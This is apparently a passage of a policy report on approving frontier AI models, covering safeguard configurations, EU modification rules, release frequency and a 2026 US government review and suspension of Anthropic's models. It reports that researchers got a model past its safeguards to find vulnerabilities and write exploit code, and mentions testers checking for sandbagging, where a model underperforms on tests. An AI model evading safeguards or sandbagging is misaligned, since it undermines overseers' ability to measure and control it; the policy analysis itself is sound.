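Safeguards can also change a product while its weights stay the same. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Nachez explains in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic applies the safeguards while the model is running, separately from the weights. Anthropic did the same on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System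 Card* (2026) calls "two configurations" of one model. Only members of Anthropic's trusted access programmes can use Mythos 5.1, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

Fable 5 also relied on a second model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and distillation to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger model, Fable 5's answers to these high-risk requests would have changed while its main model stayed the same.

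Whether Fable and Mythos count as one product or two depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. A regulator concerned with theft can treat them as one, because they share the same weights, and a thief who copied those weights would have them without either product's safeguards. They count as two if the concern is misuse by customers, because Mythos will carry out some risky tasks that Fable's safeguards block, and only customers Anthropic has approved can use Mythos.

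American drug regulators can set different conditions for different strengths of the same drug. Ibuprofen is sold off the shelf in 200-milligram tablets, but 800-milligram tablets require a prescription. An AI regulator could likewise examine a model's weights once and set separate conditions for each version the developer offers. Officials would need to test the model with its safeguards removed, since a safeguard can fail and a developer can lift it for favoured customers.

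### Four tests of sameness

A law could use several tests to decide whether two versions are the same model. Each can make two kinds of mistake.

| Test: two versions are the same model if | Versions it wrongly treats as the same | Versions it wrongly treats as different |
|---|---|---|
| Their weights are identical | Astra in its weaker and stronger harnesses | A model and a copy with rounded weights, which take up less memory |
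| The developer added little training compute | GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after the 20-cent fine-tuning | A model before and after a costly training run that barely improved it |
| They score about the same on tests | Astra and Opus 5, if Strands Agents' figure is right | One unchanged model tested by a skilled team and by a careless one |
| The developer gives them the same name | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and October 2024 | Google's "nano-banana" and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, one image model that appeared under both names in 2025 |

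Comparing weights is the easiest test to apply, because software can tell whether two files are identical. But a rule that treated any change in weights as a new model would send every small correction back for review, and it would ignore scaffolds. Officials could check added compute against a developer's records, but the amount of compute has little to do with how dangerous a particular change is.

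Measured capability is closest to what a safety regulator cares about, but test scores depend on the harness, the thinking time and the choice of subjects, as o1-mini shows. A test also stops distinguishing between models once they all score near 100 per cent. If a high score meant a fresh review, developers would have a reason to test updates half-heartedly. A rule based on names would be worse, since a developer could avoid review by keeping the old name.

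A regulator could combine the tests. It could require a record of every change to the weights, scaffold or safeguards, and repeat a fixed set of capability tests, using the best available scaffold, whenever a change looked important. If changes were frequent, the developer would have to do most of this itself. The regulator would still formally approve the model, but its officials would spend much of their time checking the developer's work, as bank supervisors do with banks.

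### The European Commission's rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large *pre-training* run, the first long stage of training, which gives it its general abilities. Anything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The Commission is the EU's executive and enforces the AI Act's rules on models that can do a wide range of tasks. It takes this broad view because techniques such as distillation and merging two sets of weights make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

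Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would almost certainly be one model under this rule. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also be one model if Anthropic built them on the same pre-training run. The Commission's April 2025 draft would have allowed a developer's own modifications to create a new model, but the final text dropped that provision, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

This broad definition is workable because the developer's duties continue after release. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk", broadly those that match the most advanced models. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks throughout the lifecycle, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept planned or existing safeguards as the reason, so Fable's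 extra filters would not entitle it to lighter treatment than Mythos.

Defining a model by its pre-training run would work badly for a one-time approval. A developer could pass the review soon after pre-training and then add dangerous abilities through later training without creating a new "model". Officials would also need the developer's records to tell whether a release counts as a new model, since companies seldom disclose whether a release uses a new pre-training run.

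A company that modifies another company's model becomes the *provider* of the modified model, and so takes on legal duties, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that is 2 × 10^25 operations. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of one of the Commission's general thresholds instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

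The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing. The new provider generally must document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the risk assessment duties.

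The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet this test, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The 20-cent fine-tuning would have fallen far short. The Commission could still act in such a case, because its guidelines treat the one-third figure as only indicative, but the FAQ presents it as the actual test. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible after a modification, and suggests that the companies address this in their contracts.

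Distillation could also produce a student model that stays below the Act's compute threshold while nearly matching the performance of a parent model far above it. A developer must usually count the computing it used to generate private training data, but not the computing that trained the parent. The Commission can still place such a student in the systemic-risk class by an individual decision.

A new scaffold uses no training compute, so it cannot meet the one-third test. Under the Act's separate rule for AI systems, a company may become a system's provider if its changes make the system high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose, such as recruitment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) finds that purpose and risk class can be harder to determine for general-purpose and agentic systems. An outside company whose scaffold made a model much better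 at hacking might have no duties under either rule, leaving only the original developer's continuing duty to assess the risks.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models relaxes some requirements for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one the developer has already assessed. For example, the developer need not publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This test is closer to the FDA's comparison of a new device with an older one than to the Commission's rule on ancestry.

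The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission says it will review them as technology and practice change. It does not appear to have revised them yet, since its official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and mentions no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes because it describes the same basic compute threshold. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has also released answers to common questions, which explain how responsibility can shift with the extent of a modification and control over the resulting system.

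The definition also affects deadlines. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that a company that significantly changes another developer's older model after August 2025 seems to fall under the rules already. The original developer's updates do not create a new model, so that developer could apparently make equally large changes and keep the 2027 deadline.

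## How often frontier models are released, and whether each could be approved first

An approval system for AI would need enough time and staff to examine each model before its developer wanted to replace it. Drug and reactor regulators can take a year or more to decide because a medicine or a reactor may stay in use for decades. Frontier developers now replace their best models every few months and sell smaller or specialised versions alongside them.

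### Releases in the year to November 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released 44 major models between the start of 2026 and 18 November, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. OpenAI released 14 of them, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta seven. That is about 50 a year. In the six weeks from 7 October, the companies released 12 models, a rate of about 100 a year.

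Other ways of counting would give higher totals. The newspaper's list of OpenAI models leaves out GPT-5.4 nano and the "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. The newspaper also covers only four companies, while Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists 2026 releases from xAI and from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

The table below covers the same four American companies over twelve months. The middle column lists general models that were their company's most capable when released. The last column lists smaller, cheaper or specialised models, and versions of a model with extra computation or different safeguards. The division is based on how the companies describe and price their products. Epoch AI supplies the dates up to June 2026. Most later dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), OpenAI's changelog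 (2026), Amar Ujala, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog post that takes its dates from the companies' pages.

| Month | Developer's most capable general model to date | Other models and versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov); GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.2 Pro (11 Dec); Gemini 3 Flash (17 Dec) |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb); Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb); Claude Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb) |
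| Mar | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 Mar); GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17 Mar) |
| Apr | Meta's Muse Spark (8 Apr); Claude Opus 4.7 (16 Apr); GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | GPT-5.5 Pro (23 Apr) |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) |
| Jun | Claude Fable 5 (9 Jun) | Claude Mythos 5 (9 Jun) |
| Jul | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna; Claude Opus 5 (24 Jul) |
| Sep | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 Sep); GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep); Claude Opus 5.5 (22 Sep) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 Sep); GPT-6 Sol and Luna; Claude Sonnet 5.5 (28 Sep); GPT-6.1 Sol (29 Sep) |
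| Oct | Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (7 Oct); GPT-6.1 Terra (late Oct) |
| Nov | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 Nov); Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov); GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 Nov); Meta's Muse Ember (9 Nov); Gemini 4 Hydrogen (12 Nov); GPT-6.2 Sol (17 Nov); Gemini 4 Neon (18 Nov) |

The table omits several smaller models, including most of Google's Flash line. Even so, the middle column has 18 entries, or one every three weeks. Some placements are debatable. For example, Anthropic (2026) described Claude Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price, so Opus 5 could go in either column.

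A model can also have more than one release date. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and offered it first to selected cybersecurity defenders, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026). Everyone else got access on 10 November. GPT-6 Astra also went to a select group of customers first, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A law requiring approval before "release" would have to specify which step counts as the release.

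### How long a leading model stays in front

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Of those 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Seven weeks somewhat understates how long it takes for a clearly better model to appear. Epoch AI treats any increase in score as a change of leader, even one small enough to be measurement error. It notes that several of the leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant improvements.

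The top-ranked model has continued to change since June, at least on a different index, published by Artificial Analysis. Google claimed first place on that index for Carbon on 28 October, with a score of 59. Twelve days later, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, which then took the lead with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Customers also switch to new models quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports data from Vercel, a company that routes software developers' requests to many AI models. Use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch, and Vercel estimates a "half-life" of about six weeks. Vercel's customers can switch models easily, so these figures probably overstate how fast hospitals or banks switch. But they explain why a developer would resist even a one-month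 delay that its competitors didn't face.

### How many models would be under review at once

The size of a regulator's queue follows from a simple formula, which engineers call Little's law:

*models under review at once = releases per year × length of a review in years*

With 40 reviewable releases a year and 30-day reviews, officials would be reviewing about three models at any time (40 × 30/365). With ten-month reviews, they would be reviewing about 33 (40 × 10/12).

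Both review lengths have precedents. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary American programme in which the government can examine certain models for up to 30 days before wider release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The FDA's target for a new drug is 12 months in total, which leaves about ten months for review after the 60 days for checking that the application is complete.

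Replacing the assumed 40 with actual counts gives a wide range:

| Which models need review | Reviews a year | Under review at once, 30 days each | Under review at once, ten months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 in the middle column above | 18 | 1.5 | 15 |
| All major releases, at the average 2026 rate | 50 | 4 | 42 |
| All major releases, at the rate of October and November | 100 | 8 | 83 |

These are averages, and developers tend to release models in clusters. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released seven models between 9 and 18 November. If the companies had applied 30 days before each launch, all seven models would have been under review at once. The formula also assumes that the regulator keeps up with applications. If officials could finish only 30 reviews a year while 50 applications arrived, the backlog would grow by 20 models a year and each new applicant would wait longer.

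A 30-day review would take up about 60 per cent of the seven weeks that the median leading model stays on top. In ten months, about six models would normally take the lead. If every developer faced the same ten-month delay, each could still have its seven weeks at the top, but the public would get every model ten months later. The order in which models took the lead would change only if some competitors were exempt.

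Foreign developers might well be exempt in practice, because a regulator could require approval for their models but could do little to stop people from downloading weights published abroad. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. It also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If the United States alone imposed ten-month reviews and nothing else changed, Chinese models would usually reach the public about three months before equally capable American ones. The delays might slow foreign competitors somewhat, since some of them may learn from the answers of released American models. A 30-day review would be too short to reverse the order, even at the smallest gap between American and Chinese models.

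### What government testers can handle

The United Kingdom and the United States both have public institutes that test frontier models, but neither institute can block a release. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it had evaluated over 30 leading models since the government set it up in November 2023. That is about 15 a year.

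The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* dates CAISI's first partnerships with developers to 2024. If testing also began that year, CAISI averaged about 17 to 30 evaluations a year, depending on the month it started. NIST's total may include tests after release and several evaluations of the same model.

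Both institutes would therefore have to test considerably more models to cover 50 releases a year. Adding their totals would not show how many models they could cover between them, because they probably tested many of the same ones.

Their tests involve much more than standard questions. CAISI often receives models with reduced or no safeguards, can test in classified settings, and brings in experts from other agencies. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the British institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), describes tests of hacking, chemical and biological knowledge, and whether a model behaves as its developer intended. Staff also try to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. In joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic, they found dozens of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse.

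The institutes still choose what to examine. In 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber abilities. An approval body would have to cover every risk the law named, apply a pass mark and defend its decisions if a developer challenged them in court. Neither Beaumont nor NIST gives the length of a typical test, so it is unclear from their totals whether 30 days would be enough for this work.

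Staffing figures are scarce. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put its technical team at more than 30 researchers in May 2024. Thirty researchers for 15 models a year is two researcher-years per model, so 50 models a year would take about 100 researchers. This estimate is rough because the institute has grown since 2024, which would raise it, and its staff also build testing tools and do research, which would lower it.

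The number of staff a regulator needs depends on how much work each model requires, not on how long each review lasts. A regulator that spent two researcher-years on each of 50 models a year would need 100 researchers whether reviews took 30 days or ten months. It would assign about 24 people to each model under a 30-day limit, but could assign two or three over ten months while reviewing many more models at once. Longer reviews require more staff only if officials use the time to do more work, as drug reviewers do. For a fixed amount of testing, assigning a larger team to each model would therefore cause much less delay without increasing total staff.

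Automation could reduce the work of testing each additional model, because staff can rerun the same tests. Human experts would still have to look for new ways around safeguards and find scaffolds that bring out a model's full ability. These are the experts developers most want to hire.

In the United States, weak legal authority and unstable leadership would be constraints as well as money. Tom's Hardware reported that, as of May 2026, CAISI had no permanent legal standing and an earlier director had been pushed out four days into the job. Congress would have to give an approval agency clearer powers and protect it from sudden changes of leadership before companies could plan around its decisions.

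### Ways to reduce the number of full reviews

A regulator could review only models that are much more capable than any before them. The top model on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times, or about seven times a year. If the regulator reviewed only these new leaders, it would have fewer than one model under review at a time, on average, with a 30-day limit and about six with a ten-month limit.

That rule would exempt a company whose model came a close second, even if its safeguards were much worse. It would also depend on small differences in scores. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 scores of 155.6, 156.3 and 158.3, each with a margin of error of several points in either direction.

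Modest gains can also have large effects. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, argues in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in November 2025, were incremental improvements, but that with their companies' coding harnesses they went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6, both slightly below the 150.0 of GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025. A rule based on gains in the index would not have covered either of the models that Willison considers a turning point.

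Officials could also give variants a shorter review. If they spent 30 days on each of the 18 main models and a week on each of the other 32 or so releases a year, they would have about two models under review at a time instead of four. This would work well for Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Officials could focus on which customers get access and how Anthropic verifies them.

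Reviews of smaller models are harder to abbreviate safely, because a small model can still be highly capable. Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's small o1-mini as the most capable model in the world for 96 days in 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, scored 155.9 on the same index, above the general-purpose GPT-5.2 at 153.8. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Google claims that its everyday model Hydrogen scored 57 per cent on a test of computer tasks, compared with 18.2 per cent for the Flash model it replaced. An abbreviated review should therefore skip only questions that the earlier review answered, such as how the company protects its weights, and should still test for dangerous abilities even if a model is small or cheap.

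Officials could also approve a plan for a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for some medical devices. This would cover many minor updates, though not training whose effects nobody can predict, and someone would have to judge whether each change fell within the plan. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55 per cent fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Its filters could be more accurate, or they could be looser and also let more attacks through. A plan would have to include a test that measured both wrongly blocked requests and missed attacks.

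The regulator could instead start its review when training starts, so that the review overlaps with development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra six months after its stated knowledge cutoff of 18 May 2026, roughly the date when its training data ends. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and gives its cutoff as June. If officials had access throughout such a period, a review of several months might add little delay.

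But the model would keep changing while they worked, so results from testing early versions during training might not hold for the finished model. A final check would still be necessary, and if it found a serious problem, the developer would have to delay the release anyway. Early review is therefore better at finding weaknesses in the developer's security and testing plans than at showing that the finished model is safe.

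### Whether the pace could change

The calculations so far treat the number of releases as fixed, but developers choose it. Between early September and 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. It could have combined several of these releases. An approval requirement would push companies to combine releases, because each application would take time and money. If the four companies each submitted two models a year, only about seven models would be under review at once, even if each review took ten months.

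The pace has also been much slower in the recent past. A ten-month review could have fitted within the 352 days when GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index. Turnover has been faster since then because several companies are competing, and one that slows down alone risks losing customers. A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of that risk, except where foreign competitors were exempt.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training curves and asked other AI companies to adopt the same measure of training progress, according to El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026). The measure, perplexity, reflects how well a model predicts text. Pachocki proposed using it to set a safe pace before models reach critical levels of capability. His proposal concerns training progress, so companies could train more slowly and still release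 many versions of each model.

Slower releases would have drawbacks. Some new versions mainly make existing abilities cheaper, and OpenAI charges 20 per cent less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. If companies bundled a year's improvements into one release, each review would also have to cover a larger change, and outsiders would have fewer chances to find problems while they were small. These are reasons to choose the pace carefully, but they do not show that a regulator must accept whatever schedule developers prefer, as people assume when they claim that approval is impossible because models change every few weeks.

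The argument is stronger against a ten-month review than against a 30-day one. At the current pace, a 30-day review would delay each of the 18 main models by only a month, if the regulator had enough staff. Ten-month reviews would require developers to change how they work, and governments would have to decide that the added safety was worth it.

### Models in use before their release

An approval requirement at public release takes effect after a model can already cause harm. By the time the developer applies, the weights exist and could be stolen, and its employees may already be using the model to write software or help build its successor. CAISI's evaluations, for example, included leading models that their developers had not released as of May 2026. If such a model can break into other computers or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, it can do damage inside the company or from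 its network even if no customer ever uses it.

Longer reviews would delay the release of finished models further. With 50 releases a year and ten-month reviews, about 42 finished models would be waiting for approval at any time. Unless the law also restricted internal use, developers' staff could use the best of these models while customers and independent researchers had access only to older ones. Public release exposes a model to misuse, but it also lets many more people find its faults.

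An approval requirement that applies only to public releases could miss some of the most dangerous models, because companies may offer them only to approved customers. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers, and GPT-6 Rosalind, its biology model, to approved organisations for internal research. To cover such models, a law would have to count giving the first outside customer access as a release.

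Legislators could require approval earlier, before a developer first uses a model internally. SB 1047 would have required a risk assessment at about that point, but not official consent. Approval at that stage would cover theft and accidents inside the company much better. It would also increase the number of decisions, since developers produce many experimental versions that they never release, and outsiders do not know how many. Officials could not approve each one without repeatedly stopping the developer's research. A rule on internal use would probably have to set conditions for how the company tests, stores and limits access to its models as they change, and let inspectors check compliance.

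## The US government's review of unreleased models in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review programme for frontier models, the closest the United States has come to approving them one at a time. Ten days later his administration used a different law against Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic took them offline. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials finished the programme's rules in August but have not published them, so these two cases are the best public evidence of how the review works.

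### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination in consultation with White House and cybersecurity officials.

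In the same 60 days the agencies had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

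Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's first release to selected outside partners, which may be well before its public launch. The order therefore also covers models that a developer offers only to approved customers. News reports, however, often describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

A model's measured ability triggers the review, not its training compute. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part, and it rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new act of Congress to create one lawfully. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July of gaps in coverage if major developers stayed out, if the criteria were too narrow, or if reviewers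 had too little time. It also noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, a week after Trump signed the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

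Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials during a call on another subject, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading developers' models.

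| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the way round Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models; Anthropic takes them offline |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
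| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Accounts differ on whether the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days. The controls lasted 18 days, and customers got Fable back a day later.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls in a letter to Anthropic. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

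Reports differ on the reasons for the restrictions. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also saw it, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, in an article carried by The Straits Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Both accounts can be accurate if the letter named a general danger, which the export laws it cited also cover, but gave no evidence about Fable. Anthropic also says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

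Officials gave a different explanation to the press. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that the order came after Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Fortune also relayed another outlet's report of suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but that outlet could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it.

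Most likely, Amazon's finding prompted the order, Anthropic's refusal hastened it, and the language about foreign militaries provided the legal grounds. A dispute from earlier in the year may also have contributed, though no public evidence shows whether it did. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

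The danger from the bypass seems to have been small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, both before and after the company changed them.

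Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick announced his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

### Why export controls were a poor fit

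Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use Fable over the internet while its weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls, and the experts said that export rules do not cover remote access. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that it is unclear what counts as an export when companies can sell a model's abilities worldwide without sending the model anywhere. Anthropic complied, and the controls ended without a court ruling on the question.

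The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised businesses to check whether their software used the two models, since a foreign employee could reach them through a sales or coding tool. An order about nationality therefore created work for many companies that were not involved in the safety problem. It also did little about the stated problem inside the United States, since an American criminal could exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign one.

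### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and that officials had asked it to start with a limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this request "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default.

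Press accounts describe the partners as government-approved, while OpenAI said in its notice only that it had shared their participation with the government. Either way, officials influenced who could use the model before they had finished the framework for such decisions. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

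### A finished framework that nobody has published

The administration finished its AI framework by its 1 August deadline, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August, and expected the rules to mirror the evaluations already under way.

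In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had previewed it to selected technology companies and had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished, as did *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) on 13 October. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release.

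The framework appears not to have been published since. By December the administration was instead setting public dates for the separate White House Accord on companies' internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The administration publicly describes the programme as collaborative and voluntary. Critics reply that companies are not free to refuse after watching Anthropic lose its best product overnight. In August, Conner argued for the Center for American Progress that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. He worried that a president could secretly favour a political ally when choosing early partners, or hold back one company's model to help a rival. He accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wanted Congress to authorise temporary restrictions on models,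 with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the programme an involuntary approval system in practice.

The charge of coercion is persuasive for June and July, though it rests on the cases of two companies. It is harder to assess for the period since August, because outsiders cannot tell which reviews have taken place or what happened to any developer that refused one.

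Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* takes a milder view of the secrecy. It suggests that the government has little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that early access mainly gives the government a head start on new ways of attacking and defending computers, which it would want to keep private. If so, the programme is closer to intelligence gathering than to product approval, and a developer's "pass" would tell the public very little.

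### Speed and reach

Anthropic received the order about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and both episodes ended well within 30 days. That is some evidence that short reviews are possible, but the Fable talks concerned one weakness in a model that testers had already examined for weeks. The talks also took unusual effort. Reuters reported that Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day and that Lutnick held regular calls with the company. A cabinet secretary could not do this for every major release, so rules that staff could apply without him would have been more useful than his involvement.

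The review before launch did not prevent the bypass that Amazon reported after the release. People will keep finding new ways around safeguards, so a government that wants to control this risk has to keep monitoring a model after approving it. It also needs a remedy milder than withdrawal, such as an order to repair the safeguards.

The restrictions also fitted the products poorly. Amazon had reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards, yet the order also stopped Mythos, which was built with fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. When the government relaxed the controls, it allowed access to Mythos first, for organisations on a list. By then officials were mainly deciding whom to trust with the model, which they could not have settled by examining the model alone.

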